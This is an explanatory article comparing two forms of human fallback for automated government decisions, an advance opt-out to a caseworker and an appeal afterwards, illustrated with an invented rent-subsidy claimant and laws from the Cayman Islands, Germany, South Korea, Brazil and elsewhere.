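# Opting Out to a Human Caseworker versus Appealing Afterwards: Two Forms of Human Fallback for Automated Government Decisions

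## The two rights and the points at which they apply

Government agencies use automated systems to settle benefit claims, tax bills and penalties, sometimes without any official looking at the individual file. A decision is solely automated if no person has real influence on the outcome. The law can provide a human fallback, which is any arrangement by which a human can take over or correct a case that an automated system would otherwise settle. There are two main forms. With an opt-out to human processing, the person affected asks before the decision that an official decide the case instead of the system. With a post-decision appeal, the person affected asks for a review after the system has decided, either inside the agency (internal reconsideration) or before an outside tribunal.

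### One claim, two entry points

In an invented example, Ruth, a warehouse worker who earns $1,100 a month, applies online for a rent subsidy open to people who earn less than $1,800 a month. The agency's system confirms her identity, pulls her earnings from the tax authority's payroll records, compares the total with the limit and issues a decision. Claimants under the limit get their money within days, and the others get a letter of refusal. Ruth's employer changed payroll companies this month, and both companies reported her wages. The system adds the two entries, gets $2,200 and refuses her.

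Ruth could have opted out at any point before the system issued its decision, most naturally on the form. Her claim would then have gone to a caseworker, an official with the training and authority to gather facts, apply the rules and decide a case from start to finish. A caseworker who saw two identical amounts from one warehouse would probably have asked for a payslip. But Ruth would have had to choose this route before she knew about the double entry.

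Ruth can appeal only after the letter arrives, when there is already an adverse decision, meaning one that refuses, cuts or reclaims a benefit or imposes a penalty. She knows that something has gone wrong, though perhaps not what, and her rent comes due while she appeals.

### When, at whose request, and how much

Each right is defined by when the official becomes involved, who brings the official in, and how much of the case the official decides.

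Timing matters because almost every automated decision has some human being behind it. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, a law review article on whether anyone should have such a right, pointed out that people choose a system's architecture, select and prepare the data from which it learns, and look after it once it is running. If "a human decision" meant a decision with some human element, every system in use would already qualify. That is no comfort to Ruth, whose problem is that nobody looked at her payroll entries. Huq concluded that the right has content only if it brings in human judgement after the machine has classified a particular person, or else takes the machine out of the case entirely. In practice those are the appeal and the opt-out, and Huq names both as forms that the right could take. (He ended up a sceptic. He found no general justification for a right to a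 human decision and preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", but his account of what the right would have to mean survives that conclusion.)

Under either right, the claimant has to ask for an official to be involved. Both rights therefore differ from a requirement that a human make a decision before every refusal.

How much the official decides is where the two come apart. An opt-out hands over the whole case by definition. An appeal may hand over very little. Huq raised the problem in connection with "meaningful" review and left it open: should the reviewer reconsider the decision on its merits, or only check that the procedure and the technology worked as they should? Ruth's appeal could take any of these shapes:

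- In a re-run, the agency puts the same or corrected data through the same system again. If nobody has corrected the double entry, the system refuses her again.
- In a record check, a person looks through the existing file and output for mistakes without investigating anew. This reviewer might spot the duplicate, or might take it for a second job.
- In a fresh decision, which lawyers call de novo review, a person decides the whole case again and owes the first outcome no deference. This reviewer can ask for the payslip.

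An agency could call any of them an appeal in its refusal letter.

*The right to human decision*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), sorts the proposals into three forms: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human decision-maker, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. Exclusion applies without a request. If lawmakers had excluded machines from rent subsidy decisions, Ruth's form would have gone to a caseworker, as would everyone else's. The paper lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed a right to human decision, though an endorsement may carry no legal force. According to the paper, the line between a "human" and an "AI" decision is not always clear, and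 hybrid decision-makers will blur it further.

### A human channel and a human decision

One common source of that blur is an ordinary phone call. Suppose Ruth gives up on the website and telephones. A clerk reads her the questions and types her answers into the same form, and the system pulls the same payroll records and refuses her. The clerk gave her a human channel, but the system made the decision. A human decision requires someone who weighs the case and can depart from the system's result.

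Official documents often treat the two rights as one. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), a white paper on protecting the public from harmful automated systems, has five principles, one of which concerns human alternatives and fallback. The good examples it gives under this principle include government-funded "navigators" who help people complete health insurance sign-up forms, the paper and telephone routes that generally remain when benefits go online, and the option of dialling zero to reach a company's operator. However, navigators don't decide eligibility, and a paper form may go to either a caseworker or a typist.

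The bad examples in the same document divide the same way. In Colorado, people claiming unemployment benefits needed a smartphone to verify their identity, and another channel would have solved that. Elsewhere, a fraud detection system wrongly flagged unemployment claims, and people lost wages and tax refunds with no chance to explain themselves or have a person review their case. They needed someone with the power to cancel the flag, and a better telephone line would have done little for them.

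The Cayman Islands' data protection regulator, the Ombudsman, defines automated decisions in much the same way. Its *Rights in relation to automated decision making* says that a decision is still automated in law if a person simply adopts the system's result "without any substantive appraisal". The guidance also recommends, as best practice rather than a legal requirement, that organisations identify staff with authority to carry out reviews and change decisions.

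### Both rights in one statute

The law behind that guidance, the Cayman Islands' *Data Protection Act (2021 Revision)* (2021), contains both rights in section 12. The section applies to any "data controller", roughly whoever determines why and how to process personal data. The Act's definition of a person includes public authorities, so the section covers a benefits department.

Under the opt-out in section 12(1), an individual can at any time give the controller written notice to ensure that no decision significantly affecting them is based solely on automatic processing of their data to evaluate matters relating to them, such as their conduct, reliability or creditworthiness. The notice can cover future decisions, so Ruth could send hers months before she claimed anything.

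Section 12(2) covers people who sent no notice. The controller must tell them, as soon as reasonably practicable, that it took the decision by automated means alone. They then have 21 days to demand that it reconsider the decision or take a new one on another basis. The controller has 21 days to reply, but the reply need only set out the steps it intends to take. Section 12 sets no deadline for the new decision.

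The two rights work as alternatives. Reconsideration under section 12 is available only against solely automated decisions, so if Ruth opts out and a caseworker refuses her claim, she must look elsewhere for an appeal. She will learn that she can demand reconsideration when the agency tells her that a machine refused her claim. But section 12 requires nobody to tell her beforehand that she may opt out, so she would have to know the statute.

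The wording also leaves some doubt about how thorough the reconsideration must be. A controller might argue that "otherwise than on that basis" applies only to making a new decision, so that re-running the automated process would be enough to "reconsider" the old one. The Cayman Islands Ombudsman, who enforces the section, however, expects the reconsideration itself to rest on something besides automated means.

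For government decisions, the exemptions matter more than any of this. Neither right applies if two conditions are met. First, an enactment must authorise or require the decision, or the decision must concern a contract with the individual. Second, the decision must grant what the person asked for, or the controller must have taken steps to safeguard the person's interests, for instance by letting them make representations. The Ombudsman's guidance uses the example of a bank loan. An approval is exempt, while a refusal is exempt only if the bank has put safeguards in place, such as explaining the logic and offering a way to challenge the result. The guidance mentions only contract cases, but benefit decisions are normally made under a statute. If the agency gives Ruth a chance to put her side, it therefore has a good argument that she can neither opt out in advance nor demand reconsideration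 afterwards under section 12.

The scheme is British in origin. The law firm Conyers, in *Cayman Islands Publishes Data Protection Bill* (2016), described the draft as "based substantially on" the United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 1998, and Mondaq's *Data Protection Cayman Islands* gives the same account of the law as published in the official gazette in June 2017. The texts support this account. Section 12 of the British Act, *Rights in relation to automated decision-taking* (2014), has the same number as the Cayman section and had the same advance notice, the same two periods of 21 days and the same exemptions, including the one for decisions under an enactment. The main difference is that in Britain an individual had to apply to a court for an order that the controller reconsider, whereas in the Cayman Islands the application goes to the Ombudsman.

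### What the Blueprint asked for

The Cayman section contains almost nothing about who should do the human work or how well they should do it, while the American Blueprint covers both at length. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) treats the Blueprint as clearly claiming a right to a human decision, though it notes the qualifier "where appropriate". It compares the Blueprint with Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has legal force.

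That qualifier applies to the opt-out. Whether an opt-out was appropriate would depend on what people could reasonably expect in the context, with particular attention to accessibility and especially harmful effects. Where it was appropriate, the White House wanted people to receive a brief, clear notice that they could opt out, with easy-to-find instructions, and it suggested user research to check that the notice worked. The human alternative had to be timely and not unreasonably burdensome, and choosing it was not to put anyone at a disadvantage.

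The fallback and appeal process carried no such qualifier. It was for anyone whom a system had failed or who wanted to contest a result. The document called for more human review, including staffing, for systems with more power over people's rights and opportunities. The review system should have staff, and the organisation running it should regularly assess whether it was handling cases in time. Where a system could withhold wages or impose an immediate financial penalty, review should be available at once or, if possible, before the harm occurred.

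The organisation also had to put a reviewer's decision into effect by entering it in every part of the automated system, reversing the consequences of the old decision and guarding against a repeat. For Ruth, this would mean correcting the payroll entry as well as paying the subsidy, or the same error could affect her again at the next check. The organisation had to maintain the human process for as long as the automated system remained in use, which would rule out setting up a review team for the launch and then letting it shrink.

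Some requirements covered both routes. Anyone who administered a system or interpreted its outputs should have regular training, including on how to avoid automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output even when other evidence should prompt doubt. Organisations should also report who chose the human alternative, how many people asked for review, and the mean and maximum waiting times.

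The Blueprint never bound any agency, and an American in Ruth's position could not have enforced it. The legal disclaimer in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *About this Document* describes it as a white paper that is "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy".

It is a little odd that the drafters demanded staffing and upkeep for the appeal but nothing equivalent for the opt-out, since the opt-out seems to need more caseworkers: somebody has to decide every opted-out case from start to finish. An agency might handle some appeals with a small unit that receives objections and checks or forwards them, but if the law entitles Ruth to a fresh decision on appeal, she needs the same caseworker that an opt-out would have given her. An opt-out that hardly anyone uses, meanwhile, may keep very few caseworkers employed. Which of the two rights obliges an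 agency to keep trained caseworkers, and when is a small complaints desk enough?

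## How opting out to a human caseworker works

An opt-out begins with a notice that an automated system will decide the case unless the person objects. The person opts out, the agency removes the case from the automated queue, a caseworker establishes the facts and decides, and someone enters the result in the agency's records. A failure at any of these steps can return the case to the automated system, sometimes without anyone noticing.

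German income tax returns, for example, include the opt-out. An act of July 2016 allowed tax offices to assess returns with no official involved, because the government feared that the offices would otherwise become unable to carry out their legal duties. According to Kube's lecture on digital tax administration, *Steuer 4.0* (2021), tax drove a wider reform that also added parallel rules to the laws on general administration and social benefits.

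Under section 155(4) of the Fiscal Code (*Abgabenordnung*), the statute on German tax procedure, a tax office may issue, correct or cancel an assessment by fully automated means as long as there is no cause for an official to handle the individual case. Haufe's *Abgabenordnung § 155 Steuerfestsetzung* reproduces the German wording, "ausschließlich automationsgestützt" (exclusively automated). Under section 150(7), any return that can lead to such an assessment must contain a section or data field where taxpayers can give information that, in their own view, calls for an official. Section 155(4) treats an entry in that field as cause. On this wording, the office cannot weigh the request first, and full automation is no longer lawful for that return after such an entry.

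### Notice and request

To give notice, an agency first has to know which decisions it makes without involving an official. Then it has to tell people early enough for them to act. Germany puts the choice on the income tax return, which has included the free-text field for every filer since the 2017 tax year.

Still, the German notice is weak on the most important point, which is that an entry in the free-text field brings in an official. Zumwinkel, Lattmann and Freys (2025), in *Steuerfalle Freitextfeld?*, a briefing from the consultancy PwC Deutschland, report that the form tells taxpayers to use the field if they have additional or differing facts to declare. A layperson could follow that instruction for years without learning what an entry does.

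People also have to know what to write. The statute refers to information, and it is unclear whether a bare "I would like a person to look at this" would be enough. *Freitextfeld in Steuererklärungen*, a note from Germany's federal chamber of tax advisers (Bundessteuerberaterkammer), gives two typical uses, which are asking for closer review of a particular legal question and declaring that the return departs from the tax authorities' reading of the law. Tax advisers can easily do either, but people without tax training would find both fairly hard.

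The chamber had called for the field as a way to avoid fully electronic processing, but it advised its members against ticking the box routinely. It warned that doing so would defeat the purpose of automation and provoke a reaction from the authorities. Its rule of thumb was to use the field where an adviser would once have attached a cover letter. This advice is sensible, but it shows how much the opt-out depends on most people not using it.

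Using the field is not always a free choice. Zumwinkel and colleagues write that if taxpayers can see that automated processing will get the tax wrong without further explanation, they have a duty to supply it. A cover letter is allowed, but Zumwinkel and colleagues recommend using the field, or at least mentioning the letter there, so that nobody can accuse the taxpayer of filing an incomplete return. The Bundessteuerberaterkammer adds that someone who deliberately leaves the field blank when an entry was necessary could be accused of a tax offence. The field therefore protects the treasury as well as the taxpayer. Because some people who fill it in would rather not deal with an official, the number of entries would be a poor measure of the demand for human decisions.

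Saying nothing also has consequences in Germany. Employers and other bodies send data straight to the tax office, and under section 150(7) those data count as the taxpayer's own statements unless the taxpayer says otherwise in the return. Suppose that Ruth lived in Germany and her wages were reported twice for income tax. If she didn't correct this in her return, the double entry would count as her own statement. Section 175b would still oblige the office to amend the assessment, normally within a four-year assessment period, because the reported data were wrong to her disadvantage. But she would then be asking for a correction after the decision, having lost the chance to opt out.

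### Out of the automated queue

Once someone has requested a human caseworker, the agency has to keep the software from deciding the case. It needs a marker that the system reads before it decides, a rule that blocks the automated result, and a work queue handled by staff. The German field works well as the marker because the request is part of the return, so it cannot arrive late or get lost.

A separate letter is riskier because the software may finish processing an electronic return before anyone opens it, and under section 155(4) the decision-making is over as soon as the automated processing ends. That may be one practical reason to mention the letter in the field. The Cayman opt-out has a harder version of the same problem. A notice there can cover future decisions, so the agency has to store it, link it to the right person and find it again when that person claims something months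 later. If a new benefits system goes live in the meantime and nobody transfers the old notices, the opt-out will have no practical effect even though it is still legally valid.

German tax offices already run a computerised risk management system that checks returns and picks some out for officials, and it also selects cases at random. Entries in the field join these cases, so the offices did not need a new queue for them. The officials work in assessment units, which held more than 40% of tax office staff in Rheinland-Pfalz, according to *Struktur der Steuerverwaltung* (2019), a report by the state's audit office, the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz.

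The field's effect depends on the share of returns that would otherwise be processed without human review, which tax administrators call the *Autofallquote*. If officials already looked at nine returns in ten, an entry in the field would seldom change who handled the case. If automation then cut that share to one in ten, most entries would create work that the office had hoped to avoid, even though the form and the statute had not changed.

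The longer wait for a human decision can also penalize claimants who opt out. Ruth's agency pays automated claims within days. If its caseworkers take six weeks, she would have to borrow money for rent while she waited, and a rational claimant in her position might well choose the automated decision instead. An agency can discourage opting out very effectively this way without refusing any requests.

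### Finding the facts and deciding

A caseworker who takes over a case needs more than the records the system used. In Ruth's case, the caseworker needs the power to ask for a payslip or telephone the employer, and written procedures for deciding a claim when the records conflict. The caseworker also needs enough training to see that two identical amounts are suspicious, and enough time to follow up.

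Kube notes that officials in German tax offices often have less than 20 minutes to check an employee's return. That may be plenty of time to deal with a missing receipt, but it is not much for a disputed point of law, which is one of the things the chamber tells its members to put in the field.

A trained official does not guarantee a careful decision either. The state auditors who examined officials' handling of returns in the Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020) found errors, some of them considerable, that had cost €175,000 in tax. The offices had no concrete instructions on how widely or intensively to check a case, and the auditors could not rule out that officials were applying inconsistent criteria and missing risks. The auditors were looking for lost revenue and did not report separately on returns where the taxpayer had used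 the field, so their findings cannot show how well opted-out taxpayers fare. The audit does show that a law can guarantee that an official handles a case without settling what the official will do, and sections 150(7) and 155(4) contain nothing on that.

Specialists can also be scarce. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz reported in 2019 that each tax office had only a few specialised posts, which limited how much the people in them could consult one another or cover for absences. Unusual cases are the most likely to need a specialist, and they may have to wait if the one who understands them is on leave.

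The caseworker also needs authority. Caseworkers can let software do the arithmetic and still control the case, provided they choose which figures go in and can depart from the result. Whether caseworkers with this authority use it is a separate and harder question.

### Entering the result

If the caseworker finds the duplicate and grants Ruth's subsidy, somebody still has to enter that decision so that she gets paid. The caseworker also needs permission to overwrite the system's data, or at least to lock a corrected value, so that the next automated check does not undo the decision.

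German law leaves room for that, because section 155(4) permits automated amendments as well as automated first assessments. A machine may therefore later alter an assessment that an official made, for example when new data arrive from an employer. It is unclear whether the taxpayer's original entry would then still count as cause to involve an official. The entry also applies to only one return, so someone with a lasting complication has to explain it again every year.

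German taxpayers who opt out can still appeal. Section 157 requires every assessment to come with instructions on how to contest it, whether a caseworker or a computer made it.

The working groups that test Germany's risk filters rely mostly on the results that officials enter after working through randomly selected cases by hand. The Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz concluded in 2020 that officials' mistakes in handling cases left no assurance that nationwide decisions about the filters rested on reliable data. An agency that lets its caseworkers' skills decline may therefore lose both its human fallback and its means of checking whether the machine is right.

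### A right to refuse that comes later

South Korea has a right that sounds like an opt-out. Under Article 37-2 of its Personal Information Protection Act, in force since March 2024, people can refuse a decision made by a fully automated system, including an AI system, if it significantly affects their rights or duties. Organisations must publish the criteria and procedures behind such decisions. When someone refuses, the organisation must either not apply the decision or take steps such as having a person process the case again, unless it has a justified reason not to.

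The right is to refuse a decision, and the remedies make most sense once that decision exists, because an organisation cannot decline to apply a result it does not yet have, and "again" implies a first round. Read that way, the Korean right works as a kind of post-decision appeal, though one that can set the outcome aside without any argument over whether it was correct. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 has a similar right to reject a solely automated decision. The verb in a statute is a poor guide to which kind of protection people have. Shany, in *From digital rights to international human rights*, an essay on the spread of the right to a human decision, observes that some laws impose a ban, while others provide an opt-out or a right of appeal.

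The Korean right covers fewer government decisions than its wording suggests. Article 37-2 excludes automatic dispositions under Article 20 of the General Act on Public Administration, which lets agencies make fully automated rulings where a statute provides for it and the agency has no discretion. A legislature might automate decisions on Ruth's rent subsidy, which has a fixed income limit, and she could not then use Article 37-2 to refuse the result. The right to refuse is also unavailable where an automated decision rests on the person's consent, a statutory basis or a contract. The right might still cover some public-sector decisions, perhaps in recruitment, but probably not the routine refusal of a benefit.

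### A person who checks only identity

An opt-out can also be real but very narrow. In 2021 the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), began using a private company, ID.me, to verify people who wanted an online account. ID.me compared a selfie with the photograph on an identity document. After an outcry over facial recognition, the IRS announced in February 2022 that people could instead have a live video interview with an agent and provide no biometric data. In 2025 the IRS still used ID.me, and people could still choose a video call over the automated face comparison.

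The agent on the call decides whether the caller is who they claim to be, but has no say over anyone's tax. For identity checks, the opt-out has most of the parts described above: a notice, an alternative queue, and a trained person who can review and accept documents. It can fail if, for instance, the wait is long or the caller has no camera.

Section 151 of the German code lets people give their tax return orally at the tax office, which documents it, if their circumstances make it unreasonable to expect a written or electronic return. This helps people who cannot manage the form, but the entry in the free-text field is what gives taxpayers a say in who assesses the return.

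### Whether people should have the choice

All of this costs money, and some scholars doubt that it brings any worthwhile benefit. Huq reached his sceptical conclusion after examining four possible grounds for the right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the idea that machine decisions lack proper reasoning or attention to the individual, and harm to society at large. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan. In 2018, under community pressure, the city gave up a highly effective machine-learning tool for locating defective water pipes and went back to human judgement, which found them at a far lower rate.

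Cary Coglianese, a law professor who reviewed Huq's article for The Regulatory Review, goes further, arguing that people subject to a flawed tool are owed a better one and that sending them to an unreliable human afterwards is no remedy. He expects people may one day demand a right to machine decisions. Lobel (2024) already argues for such a right in *Automation Rights*. She would require institutions to use AI where it outperforms people and, in some circumstances, would prohibit human intervention. Her precedent is aviation, where aircraft may fly with reduced vertical separation only on autopilot.

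Ruth's case supports this argument. A simple check for duplicate payroll entries would protect every claimant with the same problem, including those who would never opt out or appeal, while a caseworker who spots the duplicate helps only Ruth. But someone has to discover the problem before anyone can write the check. Huq himself describes Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check had flagged her in error. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it.

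The accuracy argument also applies less strongly to an opt-out than to a ban on machines. Flint's residents all lost the better tool, whereas an opt-out lets those who trust the system keep it. The person who leaves bears most of the risk of a worse decision, though other claimants are affected too, since each opted-out case takes up caseworkers' time. People may also opt out for bad reasons, hoping a caseworker will be lenient where the machine would have correctly refused them.

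Huq wrote about machine learning, in which software draws predictions from past cases and can be more or less accurate than a person doing the same, whereas a tax computation or an income test mostly applies fixed rules to records. Such a system seldom miscalculates. It typically fails because the data is bad or the form doesn't cover someone's circumstances. Coglianese accepts that machines generally have an advantage except in one-of-a-kind circumstances and fundamental choices of value. The German field exists largely for such circumstances, so a sceptic could support it without conceding much.

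Some of Lobel's evidence supports the same conclusion. She cites a study by Amit Haim in which algorithmic tools improved the work of caseworkers investigating child abuse and neglect. That is a good reason to give caseworkers better tools, which assumes that human caseworkers are still doing the job. She also gives the example of automatically clearing old criminal records, but that decision is in the person's favour, so hardly anyone would want to opt out of it.

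### Dignity, and whether an appeal would do

The main reply to the sceptics holds whether humans or machines make fewer mistakes. Shany (2025), in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights*, a white paper for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that algorithms reduce people from unique moral agents to sets of data. Being under a machine's authority, with no meaningful part in decisions about one's own life, may be humiliating in itself. He thinks a right to a human decision should cover matters such as immigration status and welfare eligibility, as well as recommendations that officials routinely follow.

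Huq had answered this before Shany wrote. He argued that in a mass system, a person may have their failings aired in front of a powerful stranger who sorts them in a hurry and may dislike them, so an impersonal machine could be kinder. This is a stronger objection to requiring a human in every case than to offering an opt-out, because it suggests that people differ about what they find degrading and could reasonably choose for themselves. Shany agrees that the law should, where possible, respect a clear preference for a machine, given proper safeguards, but he would not let consent justify leaving criminal verdicts or life-and-death medical decisions to algorithms.

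It is less clear that the choice has to come before the decision. A thorough appeal would address Shany's worries about error, bias and unexplained outcomes about as well, and the person would at least know what to complain about. The worry about human contact does not favour either right. He includes the meeting between welfare officer and recipient among the interactions that should remain human, but a caseworker can decide an opted-out claim on paper without speaking to the claimant, and an agency could offer a long and sympathetic conversation while its system made the decision.

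Only the objection to the machine's authority requires an opt-out. If it is wrong for a machine to rule on you at all, an appeal comes too late, and people whose claims succeed would have nothing to appeal against. Shany does not take the objection that far. He thinks people should be able to opt out *or* to challenge the decision before a human being, and California's rules also allow an appeal in place of an opt-out. He would accept an accessible and effective appeal to a human as compatible with the right, provided that the human can meaningfully review and reconsider the result. A fresh decision on appeal would meet that test, but a re-run would not. For tax rates and parking tickets, he thinks automation may be acceptable if there is an effective way to challenge mistakes, even one with reasonable costs attached.

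The better arguments for an opt-out in particular are practical. First, some harm occurs before any appeal could finish, as when Ruth's rent comes due. Second, some cases contain facts that the system cannot take in, and it is wasteful to issue a wrong decision and repair it later. The second argument works only for people who know that their case is unusual. Ruth did not know this, so she would have had to opt out on general suspicion, and the German chamber advises its members not to use the field that way.

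## How an appeal after an automated decision works

An appeal begins with a letter telling someone that a decision has gone against them, ideally with reasons and a deadline for objecting. The person files an objection, an official or an automated system reviews the case, and the agency carries out the result. If the data or software was at fault, the agency also needs to correct it. How much an appeal helps depends mostly on how thorough the review is and who bears the burden of waiting for it.

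### Notice, deadline and filing

*Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) found much the same sequence in comments from organisations and individuals on the Australian government's draft ethical principles for AI. People have to know that a decision has been made and that they can challenge it. They also need enough explanation to judge whether a challenge is worthwhile.

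If Ruth's letter said only that her income was too high, she might assume she had misread the limit, but she would see the mistake if it said that the agency had counted $2,200 in earnings. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed attaching roughly this kind of explanation to automated decisions. A counterfactual explanation tells people which facts would have had to be different for the result to change. In the paper's example, a loan applicant learns that the lender refused her because she earned £30,000 a year and would have accepted her at £45,000. Nobody has to explain to her how the software works, and if she actually earns £50,000, she knows to dispute the income figure.

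Counterfactuals are much less useful when the rule is wrong. If the agency's software applied an outdated income limit, Ruth's letter would repeat that limit. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that an explanation of how a system reached a result does not show whether the result complied with the relevant rules. Lyons and colleagues add that a counterfactual is unlikely to contain enough information for a court challenge, and that an organisation could word its explanations so that fewer people object.

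European law has weak notice requirements. Article 22(3) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain solely automated decisions, but Wachter and colleagues read the law as not requiring organisations to mention that right when they inform people about their automated decision-making. The drafters considered a broader duty to inform but dropped it.

Deadlines for appealing can range from days to months. In the late 1960s New York City gave welfare recipients seven days to ask for a review. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court did not find that period too short in itself, though it said fairness might sometimes require longer. People losing disability benefits had six months to seek reconsideration under the federal scheme described in the Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). A week might be enough for Ruth to get a payslip if the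 letter arrives promptly and her employer responds quickly.

The form an objection must take can decide who manages to make one. Lyons and colleagues found that none of the Australian comments described how people should request a review, for instance through a web page or by letter. The judges in *Goldberg* thought written objections unrealistic for most welfare recipients, who often lacked the education to write effectively and could not get professional help. Someone speaking to the decision-maker can also notice which points seem to matter and respond to them.

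### One claim, reviewed three ways

Suppose Ruth appeals in time. Her file contains the $1,100 she declared, the two payroll entries that took her over the $1,800 limit, the refusal, and a note she has added saying that she has only one job.

In a re-run, the system adds the same two entries and refuses her again. Her note makes no difference because the program doesn't use it. If the tax authority has since removed the duplicate, the total falls to $1,100 and she gets her subsidy. A re-run costs very little, and it may be enough for people whose employers simply reported late.

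In a record check, an official opens the file and sees that the two entries do add up to $2,200, which is over the limit. A hurried official would confirm the refusal at that point, while a more attentive one would notice the identical amounts and the note, and suspect a duplicate. But some people do have two jobs at the same wage, and the official cannot ask for new evidence, so they will probably trust the payroll record over Ruth's word. The quality of a record check depends heavily on what information someone chose to store. If each entry carried the employer's registration number, the result would be different, because the file alone would show that both came from the same warehouse.

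In a fresh decision, a caseworker decides from scratch whether Ruth earned less than $1,800. The caseworker asks for a payslip, calls the warehouse, learns that it changed payroll companies, and grants the subsidy. But if the caseworker found that she earned another $800 in cash at weekends, her income would be $1,900 and the refusal would stand, this time for a correct reason.

Other errors would produce a different pattern. Here is how the three kinds of review would cope with Ruth's problem and with two variations on it:

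| What went wrong | Re-run | Record check | Fresh decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two payroll companies reported the same wage | Refuses again unless someone has removed the duplicate | Finds the error if the file identifies the employer behind each entry | Finds it from the payslip |
| The software applied last year's lower income limit | Refuses again unless someone has updated the software | Finds the error if the official knows the current limit | Finds it |
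| The month's pay included a one-off sum that the rules exclude | Refuses again | Misses the error if the file shows only the total | Finds it by asking what the payment was for |

A small complaints unit could handle the outdated limit, because anyone with the file and the rulebook could spot it. Handling the one-off payment requires someone with the authority to investigate.

All of this depends on the agency still having the file. Aler Tubella and colleagues point out that a reviewer needs the inputs the system received and the relevant circumstances at the time. If the software learns from new data, the reviewer also needs the version that made the decision. Without those records, an official reviewing Ruth's claim in June might use June's data, and re-running the claim on updated software could give a different answer for reasons unrelated to her objection.

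One proposal is to partly automate the record check. Before using a system, the organisation would write down the legal rules in a form that a computer can test, called a compliance contract. If someone challenged a decision, a program would check whether the system followed those rules in that case. One example is Lufthansa, whose automated pricing raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. The German competition authority eventually cleared the airline. One testable rule would be that cheaper groups of seats must sell out before more expensive ones go on sale.

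This would catch the outdated income limit, but it would not help Ruth, because the system followed its rules exactly and added up bad data. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect the method to work best where the rules concern the system's own behaviour and depend little on the outside world, but many benefit disputes are about facts outside the system.

### A right to review without a right to a person

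It is easy to assume that a review must involve a human being somewhere. Article 22(3) of the GDPR lists three safeguards: human intervention, a chance to express one's views, and the right to contest the decision. Wachter and colleagues asked whether these come as a package. If they do, a person must take some part in the new decision, and that leaves three possibilities:

- A person decides without any help from the algorithm.
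- A person decides after considering the algorithm's assessment, the individual's objections, or both.
- A person monitors the data and the processing, and the system makes the new decision.

If people can instead use each safeguard separately, someone might contest a decision without asking for human intervention, and the organisation could respond with another fully automated decision. Wachter and colleagues thought the text allowed all four readings. The European Parliament had proposed an explicit right to "human assessment", but the final version left it out.

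Oddly, the individual loses the Article 22 safeguards if a person makes the new decision, because it is no longer solely automated. If the new decision is automated, the safeguards still apply and the individual can contest it again. Ruth could in theory contest several automated decisions based on the same double entry, though she would surely prefer to have a competent caseworker decide her case once.

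Brazil's general data protection law applies to public bodies as well as companies, according to Article 1 of the lower house's consolidated text (Câmara dos Deputados, *Lei Geral de Proteção de Dados Pessoais (LGPD)*, 2018). Article 20 lets people request a review of decisions that affect their interests and rest solely on automated processing of their personal data. In an article comparing Brazil's approach with the European Union's, Maranhão and a co-author trace the differences partly to how Brazilian legislators worded this right.

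In 2019 Congress approved an additional paragraph requiring that a human carry out that review. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed the paragraph in July. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2019), the government said it went against the public interest and would make many existing business models unworkable. Congress overturned five other vetoes on the same legislation but upheld this one on 2 October. As a result, another machine may now do the review, according to *Congresso aprecia veto sobre revisão de decisões automatizadas* (2019), a notice from Serpro, the state-owned data-processing company.

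A Brazilian agency can still have a caseworker review the decision, because the veto did not forbid human review. If the agency uses a machine instead, it can run a different program from the one that made the decision. A program that looked for duplicate payroll entries could find Ruth's error, whereas re-running the original program would repeat it. But someone would have had to anticipate that error and write the program beforehand.

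Brazil may change its position, though probably not soon. *Balanço da Agenda Regulatória 2025–2026* (Machado and Vieira, 2026), a progress report from the national data protection agency (ANPD), still lists Article 20 among the provisions that need regulation. ANPD's draft *Agenda Regulatória 2027-2028* includes work on criteria for possibly requiring human intervention in these reviews. It appears to schedule an impact study for the first half of 2028 and a public consultation for the second half, but gives no date for a final rule. General rules on how organisations must handle data requests, including those under Article 20, should come in the first half of 2027.

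Congress could act first. In June 2026 a committee approved a bill on the rights of AI consumers that includes human review of automated decisions, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). The Senate has passed a much broader AI bill, but the lower house postponed its vote until after the 2026 elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026). The lower house was still debating that bill, with 37 other proposals attached, on 1 October, when Senado Notícias published *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).

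### What Australian organisations had in mind

Most of the people and organisations who advised the Australian government took roughly the opposite view from Brazil's president. The government's 2019 discussion paper had proposed "contestability" as a separate principle, under which anyone affected by an algorithm should have an efficient way to challenge its use or output. The government received more than 130 written submissions and had permission to publish 116. Lyons and colleagues read all 116 and analysed the 65 that mentioned appeals, redress or related terms. Most came from academia and the private sector, so they give some idea of what institutions expect but little of what benefit claimants want.

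The submissions mostly described the appeals that already exist for human decisions. The organisation would first review its own decision, and an outside body such as an ombudsman, tribunal or court could then review it. For public decisions, the Law Council of Australia suggested internal review, then an independent regulator, then judicial review. Only a few submissions considered designing the system itself to include a way to object.

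Several insisted on a human reviewer, and one claimed that everyone has a right to have a person make the final decision. National Australia Bank disagreed in part, warning that people who remake a contested decision can introduce bias and that their results may not be reproducible. A research group at the University of New South Wales asked whether a surge of objections would hold up decisions for the people concerned.

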